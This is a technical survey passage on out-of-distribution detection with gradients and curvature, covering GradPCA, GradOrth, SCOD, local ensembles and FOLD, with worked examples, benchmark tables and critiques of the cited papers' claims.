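The 200 directions fit new ID images as well as the training images, so they describe the distribution and not just the sample. The error was 0.08 for ID images and 0.87 for SVHN, the OOD set. Wu and colleagues define the error as a ratio of lengths, but they also report that the 200 directions hold about 90% of the variance, which fits the ID error better if the ratio is of squared lengths. The gap between ID and OOD is very large under either definition.

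The OOD gradients are nevertheless far from random. Depending on the reading, 13% or 24% of their squared length lies inside the subspace, compared with about 0.002% for a random direction in 11.17 million dimensions. Training on the house numbers would apparently change the network in many of the same ways as training on the familiar photographs.

Wu and colleagues also measured the average distance from a test gradient to the closest training gradient, after scaling all gradients to length one.

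| Space | ID test images | SVHN | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole gradient | 1.32 | 1.87 | 0.55 |
| 200-dimensional subspace | 0.49 | 1.84 | 1.35 |

These figures are probably squared distances. If they were plain distances, a closest neighbour at 1.87 would mean that every training gradient points away from the test gradient, since perpendicular vectors of length one are 1.41 apart. That is impossible here because the training gradients sum to zero once their mean is subtracted. As squared distances, the figures correspond to cosines with the closest training gradient of 0.34 for ID images and 0.07 for OOD images before the reduction, and 0.76 and 0.08 after it. The reduction barely moved OOD images but brought ID images closer to the training data, presumably by removing variation specific to each image.

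The method also discards the part of the gradient outside the subspace, where ID and OOD images differ most. Wu and colleagues consider the reconstruction error to require too much computation to use as a score. But if the subspace's directions are perpendicular and have length one, the error's squared length is the squared length of the whole gradient minus that of the reduced gradient, which takes almost no extra computation once the gradient is available.

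Both measurements come from one network and one far-OOD set, and the favourable numbers were obtained with the 200-dimensional PCA subspace. Using the class means instead loses much more of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, this substitution raised the FPR95 of KNN from 21.55% to 39.14%. Wu and colleagues report no reconstruction error for ImageNet, where they use only class means.

### GradOrth: projecting the last-layer gradient

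GradOrth, from Behpour and colleagues, restricts the idea to the last layer and finds the subspace from activations. It collects the feature vectors h of ten training images per class on ImageNet, or five on CIFAR. A singular value decomposition of these vectors, which amounts to PCA without subtracting the mean, gives the smallest set of directions that holds 97% of their squared length. For a test image, GradOrth computes the same gradient as GradNorm, with a uniform target, and projects it onto these directions. The score is the length of the projection, and a low score marks an image as OOD.

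Behpour and colleagues use the outer product to justify GradOrth's use of activations. Each class's part of the gradient is a multiple of h, so if h lies in the subspace, the gradient does too. Seleznova and colleagues object that nothing formally connects the main directions of the activations with those of the gradients. The outer product does connect them, but only for the feature factor h. GradOrth does not restrict the direction of the residual r.

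The same outer product removes the need for a backward pass. If the columns of S are the retained directions, the projected gradient is S Sᵀh rᵀ, and its L2 norm is

‖Sᵀh‖₂ ‖r‖₂, with ‖r‖₂² = Σₖ pₖ² − 1/C.

In the three-class example with h = (2, 1) and p = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), the residual has length 0.42. If the retained subspace is the axis of the first feature, the projection of h has length 2, and the score is the product of the two lengths, 0.84. GradOrth is therefore close to GradNorm, but it uses L2 norms instead of L1 norms and the projection of the feature vector instead of the full vector.

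Behpour and colleagues explain the method by the angle between the gradient and the subspace, but the score is a length. Doubling h without changing its angle doubles its projected length. They report that the method reduces FPR95 by 2.71 to 8.05 percentage points compared with strong existing detectors. Since the formula uses only h and p, this gain supports combining a feature subspace with an output score, and it can be explained without gradients containing any further information.

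### NTK alignment

GradPCA starts from a theory of why ID gradients should lie in a small subspace. Let f(x) be a single output number for input x, such as one logit. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the matrix with entries

Θᵢⱼ = ⟨∇f(xᵢ), ∇f(xⱼ)⟩,

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. If an entry is near zero, learning one image has almost no effect on the other.

During training, the NTK tends to align with the classes. Its entries grow large for two images of the same class and stay small for images of different classes, so sorting the images by class produces blocks of large entries along the matrix's diagonal. Seleznova and colleagues show this pattern for three networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, using 12 training images from each of the ten classes.

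If the alignment were perfect, every image would have the mean gradient of its class, and the gradients of a million images in C classes would span at most C directions. The gradients of real images deviate from this ideal, and the theory treats the deviation as a small error term added to the block structure.

Alignment depends on the network having learned its classes. When Seleznova and colleagues trained a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels corrupted, its test accuracy fell from 88% to 41%, and GradPCA's average AUROC fell from 86.51% to 60.41%. The feature vectors would presumably cluster less well too, so this result is consistent with the theory but is not evidence that gradients work better than activations.

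### The GradPCA algorithm

PCA on the gradients needs a covariance matrix with one row per weight. The NTK has one row per training image and the same nonzero eigenvalues, so it can replace the covariance matrix, but it is still too large for ImageNet's training set. GradPCA uses the block structure to replace all images of a class by their mean gradient, which leaves a matrix with one row per class. Before deployment, it does the following:

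1. Compute the mean gradient of each class and the mean of all gradients.
2. Subtract the overall mean from each class mean.
3. Form the C × C matrix of inner products between the results and compute its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
4. Keep the leading eigenvectors that together hold 99% of the variance, and convert them into directions in the space of gradients.

For a test image, GradPCA computes the gradient, subtracts the overall mean and projects the result onto the retained directions. The score is the fraction of the gradient's length that remains after the projection.

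Suppose three classes have the mean gradients (3, 0, 1), (0, 3, 1) and (0, 0, 1). Their overall mean is (1, 1, 1), and subtracting it leaves (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). The inner products of these vectors form a matrix with rows (5, −4, −1), (−4, 5, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), whose eigenvalues are 9, 3 and 0. The two nonzero eigenvalues correspond to the directions (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which span the plane of the first two weights. Images A and B from the start of this section have gradients (7, 4, 3) and (3, 4, 7), which become (6, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 6) after the same subtraction. Their scores are 0.96 and 0.52.

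C classes give at most C − 1 directions, because the centred class means sum to zero. GradPCA kept 568 of the 999 possible directions on one ImageNet network and 432 on another. Estimating the class means takes little data. With 10% of the ImageNet training set, the AUROC on one network was 90.30%, compared with 90.22% with the full set.

Seleznova and colleagues criticise Wu and colleagues for treating the class means as principal directions, although class means are generally not perpendicular. Overlap between the directions changes the distances KNN uses, but it matters less for the scores that use a linear classifier, which can learn to correct for it.

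The class-mean shortcut loses useful information. A variant called GradPCA-Batch applies PCA to the individual gradients of up to 5,000 training images. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average AUROC from 95.96% to 99.31% for a network pretrained on a larger dataset, and from 92.85% to 93.55% for one trained only on CIFAR-10. ID gradients evidently vary within a class in ways that a detector should treat as normal. Wu and colleagues' reconstruction errors also suggest this, since ten directions left most of the error and 200 removed it.

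### What the theorems guarantee

Seleznova and colleagues prove that for any detector, there is some OOD distribution on which it does no better than guessing. They therefore define OOD more narrowly, as anything outside the support of the ID distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs that can occur under it. Under this definition, whether an input is OOD depends only on the ID distribution.

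Let φ(x) be any vector computed from an input x, such as its gradient, logits or feature vector. If φ is continuous at x, a sufficient condition for x to be OOD is that φ(x) has a nonzero component v perpendicular to the subspace spanned by φ over the whole ID distribution. This is because ID vectors are perpendicular to v with probability one. If x were in the support of the ID distribution, inputs close to x would occur with positive probability, and by continuity their vectors would also have a component along v, which is a contradiction.

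This gives a certificate for individual inputs without assuming anything about the shape of either distribution. The certificate is one-sided, because an input whose vector lies entirely inside the subspace may be ID or OOD.

The certificate also requires the exact subspace, and no finite sample provides it. A network with 25 million weights has far more gradient directions than training images, so almost any new ID image has some component outside the span of the training gradients. A second theorem allows for error. Suppose the true covariance matrix has exactly C nonzero eigenvalues, the smallest of which is λ, and the estimated matrix differs from it by at most ε in the spectral norm. Then x is certainly OOD if the squared share of φ(x) inside the estimated subspace is below

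1 − 2ε/(λ − ε).

The threshold falls from 0.78 when ε is a tenth of λ to zero when ε is a third of λ, at which point the theorem can no longer certify anything.

The assumption of exactly C nonzero eigenvalues is a more serious limitation. If images of the same class have slightly different gradients, that variation is part of the ID distribution, and more data will not remove it. The true covariance matrix then has more than C nonzero eigenvalues, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though NTK alignment makes the additional eigenvalues small. The results with GradPCA-Batch and with 200 PCA directions suggest that these eigenvalues are not negligible.

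In practice, GradPCA does not use the certificate. Neither ε nor λ is known for a real network, and the usual threshold rejects 5% of ID images, whereas a valid certificate would reject none. The theorems give a reason to expect the share to be informative, but the evidence that it separates real datasets is experimental.

The detector can work only if the ID vectors span fewer dimensions than the vectors of all possible inputs. If both sets span the same space, the share is 1 for every input and the detector never rejects anything. This condition guarantees only that some possible input leaves the ID subspace, and the OOD images that a system actually meets might all stay inside it. Seleznova and colleagues give an example of an ideal φ that sends every ID input to one fixed vector and every OOD input to zero. This example fails their own test because the zero vector lies in every subspace.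 Sending OOD inputs to a nonzero vector perpendicular to the ID vector would fix it.

### The case for gradients over activations

Seleznova and colleagues use these conditions to compare three choices of φ. Logits are unsuitable because a classifier with C classes has only C logits, and ID images need all of them. Late hidden activations are better because neural collapse confines them to about C of their dimensions, but this structure weakens in earlier layers. It is also unclear whether OOD images leave the subspace, and research on adversarial examples shows that attackers can make an image imitate the hidden features of another class. For gradients, Seleznova and colleagues cite evidence that NTK alignment occurs more often than neural collapse and appears earlier in training. They add that gradients have far more dimensions, so an OOD image should be much less likely to fall in the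 ID subspace, whether by chance or through an attack.

The objection to logits is sound. The argument from dimensions is weaker, because the number of weights overstates the freedom of the gradients. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and its gradient is a function of these values, however many weights the network has. Gradients are not necessarily harder to imitate either, since an image that copies another's feature vector h also copies its entire last-layer gradient. The SVHN gradients that Wu and colleagues measured had thousands of times more of their squared length inside the ID subspace than random directions would.

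Whether the argument applies to GradPCA depends on which layer's parameters the detector uses. In the main text, Seleznova and colleagues say that the default detector uses the parameters of the last hidden layer, which might mean the layer that produces h. In the appendix, they identify these as the parameters of the classifier, which is the last linear layer. Their memory estimate of 78 MB for CIFAR-100 is consistent with the appendix, since it is the space needed to store 100 gradients of a 2,048 × 100 weight matrix at four bytes per weight.

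GradPCA also differentiates a single output, and the paper gives three versions of the default: the largest logit, the average of the logits and their sum. For the sum, the residual is a vector of ones, so the last-layer weight gradient has C columns, each equal to h. Averaging divides each column by C. In both cases, the inner product of two weight gradients is the inner product of their feature vectors times a constant, which cancels when the projected length is divided by the full length. The bias gradient is the same for all images, so subtracting the mean removes it.

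With the sum or the average, the default GradPCA score is therefore exactly the share of the centred feature vector that lies in the span of the centred class means. It is a PCA score on activations, close to the NeCo detector described earlier, and needs no backward pass. The NTK of this layer is just the matrix of inner products between feature vectors, so alignment means that the features cluster by class, which is the property that Seleznova and colleagues consider less dependable. Their figures of aligned kernels use the parameters of all layers, so they don't show that the last layer's gradients have an advantage over its features.

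If the gradient is taken of the largest logit instead, it has h in the column of the predicted class and zeros elsewhere. Images with different predictions therefore have perpendicular gradients, so the kernel has blocks even if the features have no structure. If the network has many classes and classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the score is approximately the cosine between h and the mean feature vector of the predicted class, which also requires only a forward pass.

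GradPCA can use any layer, and the argument for gradients could still hold in earlier layers, where h no longer determines the gradient. In their appendix, Seleznova and colleagues applied GradPCA separately to the parameters of different parts of each network. The table gives average AUROCs in percent. A block is a group of layers, numbered from input to output, and a unit is a pair of convolutional layers within a block.

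| ID set and network | Last layer | Best inner part | Worst inner part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNetV2-50, pretrained | 95.96 | 98.00 (block 4) | 87.06 (block 2) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 92.85 | 96.42 (block 3) | 44.18 (block 1) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNetV2-50, pretrained | 94.01 | 97.21 (block 3, unit 3) | 83.03 (block 3, unit 4) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 86.04 | 87.47 (block 4, unit 2) | 65.45 (block 3, unit 1) |

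On all four networks, some inner part outperformed the last layer, whereas in the tests of gradient size, deeper gradients rarely helped. But choosing the best part required the OOD test data, and neighbouring parts could perform very differently. On the pretrained CIFAR-100 network, the best and worst units were adjacent. Seleznova and colleagues acknowledge that the best choice does not transfer between models.

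They also did not apply the same PCA to the activations entering these inner layers, so the gain might come from the error signals, which would support using gradients, or just from using earlier activations, which a forward pass already provides.

The choice of output also affects the gradients of the inner layers. With summed logits, the error signal that reaches h is the sum of the columns of W. Ordinary gradient descent never changes this sum, because the residual of the cross-entropy loss adds up to zero over the classes, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero. The direction of the inner gradients would then depend largely on what remains of the last layer's initial weights. Comparing layers using only the largest logit would be easier to interpret, because that output does not have this problem.

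### Sorting unlabelled deployment data

Gradients can also help to collect training examples for a detector. A deployed system gathers many unlabelled images, some ID and some OOD. SAL, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2024, and Medix both sort these images by how far their gradients deviate from the mean training gradient, and then train a detector on the labelled ID images and the suspected OOD images. For Medix, Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025) compute the gradient of each unlabelled image with the predicted class as its label, and take the median of each gradient entry across the collection. When they added SVHN images to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between this median and the mean training gradient rose steadily. Medix therefore repeatedly removes the images whose absence reduces the distance most, and stops when further removals make little difference.

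At a minimum of the training loss, the mean training gradient is zero, so for a well-trained network the distance between the mean and the median gradient is close to the median gradient's length. Direction still matters, because images whose gradients push a weight the same way shift the median, while opposing gradients tend to cancel. But an OOD image with a confident prediction has a gradient near zero under the predicted label, so it is hard to detect this way.

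Abbas and colleagues report an average FPR95 2.60 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 1.32 points lower on CIFAR-100 than WOODS, an earlier method that also learns from unlabelled deployment data. They also prove that the fraction of ID images wrongly removed is at most π/(1 − π), apart from a term that shrinks as the collection grows, where π is the proportion of OOD images. This limit is 11% if a tenth of the images are OOD and 100% if half are. The proof assumes an ideal filter that keeps exactly as many images as there are ID images, and the step-by-step removal only approximates this filter. Any filter that keeps this number satisfies the bound, even one that chooses at random, because each ID image it wrongly removes leaves room for exactly one OOD image, so the evidence that the gradients help comes from the experiments.

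## Curvature and the sensitivity of parameters

GradPCA divides directions in parameter space into those that in-distribution gradients occupy and the rest. Curvature allows a finer distinction, because training data determine some combinations of weights precisely, others loosely, and many hardly at all.

Suppose a model with two weights predicts f = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and its training loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Of its 26 training inputs, 25 are (2, 0) and one is (0, 1). Moving θ₁ by 0.1 from its best value changes 25 predictions and raises the loss by 0.5. Moving θ₂ by the same amount changes one prediction and raises the loss by 0.005.

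The gradient of f is the input itself, so the test inputs A = (2, 1) and B = (1, 2) have gradients of equal size. But A's prediction depends mostly on θ₁, which the data fix tightly, while B's depends mostly on θ₂, for which many values fit the data almost equally well. A gradient component therefore indicates more uncertainty when it lies along a loosely fixed direction. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) makes the same point about neural networks, where parameter changes that barely affect the training loss can still alter predictions on OOD inputs.

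### The Hessian and the Fisher information matrix

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Near a minimum, a small change δ in the weights raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. In the example, H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For any H, the eigenvectors are the directions to compare, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector.

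The Fisher information matrix describes how the weights affect the model's predictions. For one input x it is

F(x) = Σₖ pₖ (∇log pₖ)(∇log pₖ)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the classes and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. A small change δ shifts the predicted distribution by a KL divergence of about ½δᵀF(x)δ. The formula weights each label by the model's own probability, so it needs no true label. Averaged over the training set, F is essentially the covariance matrix of the training gradients, without the subtraction of a mean. Its leading eigenvectors are thus close relatives of the PCA directions in the previous section.

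Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, use the Fisher matrix instead of the Hessian because it requires only first derivatives and never has negative eigenvalues. For cross-entropy, the two differ by a term that multiplies each logit's second derivatives by its residual, and the residuals are small once the network fits its training data. In ReLU networks, this term is exactly zero only for weights in the same layer, though Sharma and colleagues state that it is zero without that restriction. For example, if f = θ₂ max(0, θ₁x), the mixed derivative with respect to θ₁ and θ₂ equals x whenever the unit is active.

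### Weighting a gradient by inverse curvature

The Laplace approximation turns curvature into uncertainty. It starts from the Bayesian view that many settings of the weights are possible, each with a probability proportional to exp(−L(θ)), where L is the total training loss, including weight decay. At the trained weights θ* the gradient of L is zero, so a second-order expansion gives

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*).

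Substituting this into the exponential produces a Gaussian distribution with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. The next step is to see how this spread in the weights affects an output f with gradient g. To first order, f changes by gᵀ(θ − θ*), and the variance of that quantity is gᵀ times the covariance times g. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, give this derivation under its statistical name, the delta method. The result is

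Var(f) ≈ gᵀH⁻¹g = Σⱼ gⱼ²/λⱼ,

where gⱼ is the component of g along the j-th eigenvector and λⱼ is the curvature there. For input A, the variance is 4/100 + 1/1 = 1.04. For input B, it is 1/100 + 4/1 = 4.01, almost four times as large, although the two gradients have the same norm.

The Gaussian approximates the distribution over weights only near one trained solution. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) calls the approximation pragmatic and local, since the true distribution may have several separate peaks.

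In practice, large networks have a vast number of eigenvalues close to zero, and dividing by them makes the variance extremely large. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant to every eigenvalue, but too large a constant erases the curvature information. If both eigenvalues in the example rise by 10,000, the variances of A and B differ by less than 1%, and the score is nearly proportional to the squared gradient norm.

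### Local ensembles and SCOD

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, treat the near-zero eigenvalues as the signal. They remove the m directions of highest curvature from the gradient and use the length of what remains as the score, without dividing by any eigenvalue. With m = 1, input A scores 1 and input B scores 2. The score approximates how much predictions would vary across models that fit the training data equally well. To check this, they trained 20 networks from different random seeds on each of four small tabular datasets. The correlation between the score and the spread of the networks' predictions ranged from 0.50 to 0.87.

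Their test on photographs of faces used unfamiliar combinations of familiar attributes. In one training set, every man wore eyeglasses and no woman did, so a network could learn to classify by either attribute. The OOD images broke this pattern, and the network misclassified 98% of them. The score reached an AUROC of 77.0% with the gradient of the loss, compared with 73.8% for the maximum softmax probability, but only 36.4% with the gradient of the prediction. When the label was "attractive" instead of "male", the loss version also fell below 50%. Madras and colleagues observed that the loss version tended to succeed and fail together with softmax confidence, so the two may measure much the same thing.

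SCOD, the detector of Sharma and colleagues, scores an input by how much its prediction would change on average if the weights varied according to the Laplace approximation. With Σ as the covariance of the weights, this expected change is proportional to

tr(F(x)Σ) = Σₖ pₖ (∇log pₖ)ᵀ Σ (∇log pₖ),

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is the Laplace quadratic form averaged over the possible labels.

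SCOD uses random projections and a single pass over the data to estimate only the leading eigenvectors of the training set's Fisher matrix. It gives all other directions the full prior variance. The score then equals the squared size of the gradients minus most of the part that lies along the leading eigenvectors, which the training data constrain tightly. This resembles the reconstruction error from the previous section, except that it also grows with the size of the gradient. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) criticises common simplifications of the Hessian for giving discarded directions zero variance, which makes a model look too certain. SCOD instead overestimates uncertainty.

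The table shows some of Sharma and colleagues' results as AUROCs in percent. The regression network estimates the rotation of a handwritten 2. The second network classifies the digits 0 to 4, and the third is a DenseNet-121 restricted to five CIFAR-10 classes, with Tiny ImageNet as the OOD set.

| Detector | Rotation | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOD, all layers | 90.9 | 96.3 | 90.8 | 141 |
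| SCOD, last layers | 95.2 | 96.4 | 93.2 | 57 |
| Local ensembles | 67.7 | 95.7 | 91.9 | 152 |
| Output entropy | 50.0 | 95.8 | 92.2 | 11 |

SCOD helped most on regression, where the network outputs a single number without a measure of confidence. On the two classification tasks, it improved on the entropy of the softmax probabilities by at most one point, and on CIFAR-10 the whole-network version did worse than entropy. Sharma and colleagues did not compare SCOD with detectors that use hidden features, such as the Mahalanobis score, although these detectors also work on regression networks.

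On CIFAR-10, using only the last layers works better than using the whole network, for two possible reasons. Sharma and colleagues suspect that early layers represent generic features that suit most natural images. Memory limits also allowed only 12 directions for the whole network of about seven million weights, compared with 30 for the last layers, so the whole network's poorer result may reflect a cruder approximation.

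### Replacing the curvature with a constant

If curvature carries useful information, ignoring it should make detection worse. *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2023) tests this by replacing the last layer's Hessian with a constant times the identity matrix. It compares this version with three standard curvature approximations on OpenOOD, a benchmark with fixed datasets and test procedures.

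| ID set | OOD data | Best curvature version | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 89.54 | 90.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 92.09 | 92.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 81.66 | 81.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 80.17 | 80.79 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 81.86 | 81.88 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 89.45 | 89.45 |

These AUROCs differ by less than one point, so the constant is at least as good for practical purposes. It also simplifies the calculation, because every logit then has the same variance, ‖h‖₂² times a constant, and the method needs only the logits and the norm of the feature vector.

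Grünefeld and colleagues give two further reasons for using the constant. The first is that curvature estimated from the wrong data can mislead. They trained a small language model to classify posts from 20 newsgroups, then estimated its curvature from one group of topics at a time. Each estimate understated the uncertainty on its own topics. The constant's ranking of test posts had a rank correlation of 0.979 with the ranking from full-data curvature, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for the estimates from single groups of topics.

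Second, they argue that damping dominates nearly all directions in a large network, so the inverse Hessian is close to a constant. The exceptions are the few directions of high curvature, which may matter most for detection. Wu and colleagues' PCA results suggest that ID gradients lie mostly along these directions, in which case ignoring curvature would inflate the scores of ID images in particular. The high rank correlation suggests that this effect was small on the newsgroup data, but that test did not include OOD inputs.

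### Fisher–Rao sensitivity

With a constant covariance, SCOD's score reduces to the trace of F(x), which is Σₖ pₖ‖∇log pₖ‖₂². The trace measures how sensitive a prediction is to small random changes in the weights, regardless of how tightly the training data constrain those weights. In *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) propose this trace as an OOD score and find that it is higher for OOD inputs. "Fisher-Rao" refers to the Fisher–Rao metric, which uses the Fisher matrix to measure distances between probability distributions.

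In the last layer, the trace has a simple form. The gradient of log pₖ is, up to its sign, the outer product of h with p minus the one-hot vector for class k. The squared length of that residual is 1 − 2pₖ + Σⱼ pⱼ², and averaging over k with weights pₖ gives

tr F(x) = ‖h‖₂² (1 − Σₖ pₖ²).

In the earlier three-class example, with h = (2, 1) and p = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), the trace is 5 × 0.49 = 2.45. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a geometric connection between feature magnitude and output uncertainty. The trace is also almost the same score as ExGrad, which multiplies the same output factor by the L1 norm of h.

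The formula's two factors therefore conflict in the same way that probably made ExGrad weak on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues also see limitations in the product and replace it with a sum, which they relate to the additive scores of other detectors. An online summary of *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* lists AUROCs for an ImageNet transformer with Places365 as the OOD set: 86.28% for the product, 89.51% for the sum and 90.83% for ViM. The sum combines output uncertainty with the sizes of the feature vector's components inside and outside a chosen subspace, so it resembles ViM in both ingredients and performance.

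### The curvature of familiar and unfamiliar data

The Laplace methods measure curvature on the training set and use it to weight a test gradient. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) instead measured the curvature of the loss on the test data. They kept the trained weights fixed and computed the Hessian of the average loss over each dataset. The table shows the largest eigenvalue of each Hessian.

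| ID set | ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 203 | 1,228 | 3,417 |
| CIFAR-100 | 317 | 682 | 2,348 |
| ImageNet-200 | 549 | 942 | 1,148 |
| ImageNet-1k | 702 | 1,171 | 1,972 |

On all four benchmarks, curvature rises from ID to near-OOD to far-OOD data. The far-OOD average for ImageNet-200 appears to leave out one of the three datasets, iNaturalist. Including it would make the average 1,627. Dataset averages do not show whether a single image can be detected, so Park, Jung and colleagues also computed the Hessian's trace for individual images. The ID values clustered near the low end, while the OOD values were larger and more spread out.

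Computing a whole-network Hessian for every image is too slow for a practical detector. Their method, FOLD, therefore takes second derivatives with respect to the feature vector h instead of the weights. The function it differentiates is log Σₖ exp(fₖ), whose Hessian with respect to the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. The logits are a linear function of h, so the chain rule gives the feature Hessian as W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ. With wₖ as the column of W for class k, its trace is

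Σₖ pₖ‖wₖ‖² − ‖Σₖ pₖwₖ‖².

This is the variance of the class weight vectors when the class is drawn from p. It also equals the sum of pⱼpₖ‖wⱼ − wₖ‖² over all pairs of classes. Splitting probability between a dog and a truck therefore adds more to the trace than splitting it between two dog breeds with similar weights. In the three-class example, the trace is 0.910 − 0.502 = 0.41.

The feature Hessian is an imperfect substitute for the original Hessian. Park, Jung and colleagues write that its trace increases steadily with the size of the shift, but the average trace they report on CIFAR-100 is 0.55 for ID data, 1.39 for near-OOD data and 1.26 for far-OOD data. Both OOD averages are still well above the ID average, which is what detection requires.

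They also prove that the expected trace is larger for OOD data in a two-class model with Gaussian features. The proof assumes that the average logit is no further from zero for OOD data than for ID data, which means the classifier is typically no more confident on OOD data. It therefore does not show that the trace can detect overconfident predictions like the one on the house number.

### Partial normalisation

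An overconfident prediction makes p nearly one-hot and the trace nearly zero, so the image looks familiar. To counter this, FOLD divides the feature vector by ‖h‖^α, with α between 0 and 1, and recomputes the probabilities before taking the trace. The table applies this to the three-class example and to a second image whose feature vector points in the same direction but is ten times as long.

| α | Trace for h = (2, 1) | Trace for h = (20, 10) |
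|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without normalisation, the length of h almost entirely determines the difference between the two images. Full normalisation removes the effect of length, and partial normalisation reduces it.

Apart from the bias, dividing h by ‖h‖^α divides every logit by the same number, so the new probability of class k is proportional to pₖ raised to the power 1/‖h‖^α. FOLD therefore needs only the original probabilities, the feature norm and the last layer's parameters. Although the method starts from the curvature of the loss over millions of weights, it adds only a short calculation after the forward pass, and its running time is close to that of the forward pass alone.

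### FOLD's results

Park, Jung and colleagues compared FOLD with existing detectors on OpenOOD. The table shows AUROCs in percent, averaged over the near- and far-OOD sets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1k | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 91.88 | 79.46 | 86.23 | 84.44 | 85.50 |
| KNN | 92.19 | 81.66 | 88.52 | 82.55 | 86.23 |
| ReAct | 89.31 | 80.52 | 88.13 | 87.15 | 86.28 |
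| FOLD | 92.46 | 81.94 | 88.65 | 85.74 | 87.20 |
| FOLD with ReAct | 92.30 | 82.22 | 89.07 | 88.04 | 87.91 |
| AutoFOLD | 92.46 | 79.76 | 88.37 | 84.38 | 86.24 |

FOLD averages about one point higher than KNN and ReAct. Nearly all of its lead over KNN comes from ImageNet-1k, where ReAct does better than FOLD. On the other three benchmarks, FOLD and KNN are within 0.3 points of each other. Clipping the features with ReAct before computing the trace raises FOLD's average to 87.91%. In FPR95, FOLD ties with ViM at 42.42%, and combining FOLD with ReAct lowers this to 40.12%.

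The best α is close to 1 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.2 on ImageNet, and FOLD chooses it using a separate set of OOD images. AutoFOLD instead creates artificial OOD examples from ID images by removing the logit of the correct class. AutoFOLD's average of 86.24% is no better than KNN's, so FOLD's lead depends on having OOD images for tuning. Other detectors often use OOD images for tuning too.

Park, Jung and colleagues also applied the normalisation to MSP, which makes it possible to separate its effect from that of curvature.

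| ID set | Normalisation | MSP | FOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 89.83 | 89.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | full | 92.01 | 92.46 |
| ImageNet-200 | none | 87.41 | 87.81 |
| ImageNet-200 | partial | 88.31 | 88.65 |
| ImageNet-200 | full | 87.65 | 62.23 |

On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement comes from the normalisation, and without it FOLD does no better than MSP. With the better normalisation on each dataset, the curvature formula adds less than half a point.

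Full normalisation makes FOLD perform very badly on ImageNet-200. Park, Jung and colleagues attribute this to the loss of information about feature length, but MSP loses the same information and still reaches 87.65%. The trace formula is a more likely cause. Dividing the features by their full length makes the logits small and the 200 probabilities nearly equal. Small differences in these probabilities then affect the trace mainly through the distance between each class's weight vector and the average weight vector, so the score depends more on which classes gain a little probability than on how concentrated the prediction is.

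## Gradients in generative and language models

The classifier detectors described so far need a stand-in for the missing label, and their results depend heavily on which stand-in is used. Generative models learn the distribution of the data, and many can compute the likelihood p(x) of an input, or a bound on it. They avoid the label problem because their training objective, the log-likelihood log p(x), needs no label. Statisticians call the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the parameters the score vector.

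### Why likelihood fails and what the score vector adds

Rejecting inputs with low likelihood fails to detect distribution shift on standard test sets. A model trained on CIFAR-10 typically assigns higher likelihood to SVHN's house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) reproduced this in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* with Glow, a network that maps images to noise through invertible steps. They also found it in a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) attribute such errors in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* to the likelihood's sensitivity to low-level image statistics.

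For images, p(x) is a density, or probability per unit of volume, and simple images occupy very little volume. Dauncey and colleagues calculate that a region containing every MNIST digit fills at most 10⁻¹¹⁶ of the space of greyscale images of that size. If a model assigned this region a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the average density there would be at least 10¹⁶ times that of a uniform distribution.

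Volume also depends on how a file encodes the image. Converting 20 CIFAR-10 images from red-green-blue to hue-saturation-value coordinates shifted their log-likelihoods by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per pixel value, depending on the image, while one model's averages for CIFAR-10 and SVHN differ by only 1.07. The conversion adds a term to log p(x) that does not depend on the weights, so it disappears from the score vector. This removes one source of error but does not guarantee that the score vector separates ID from OOD images.

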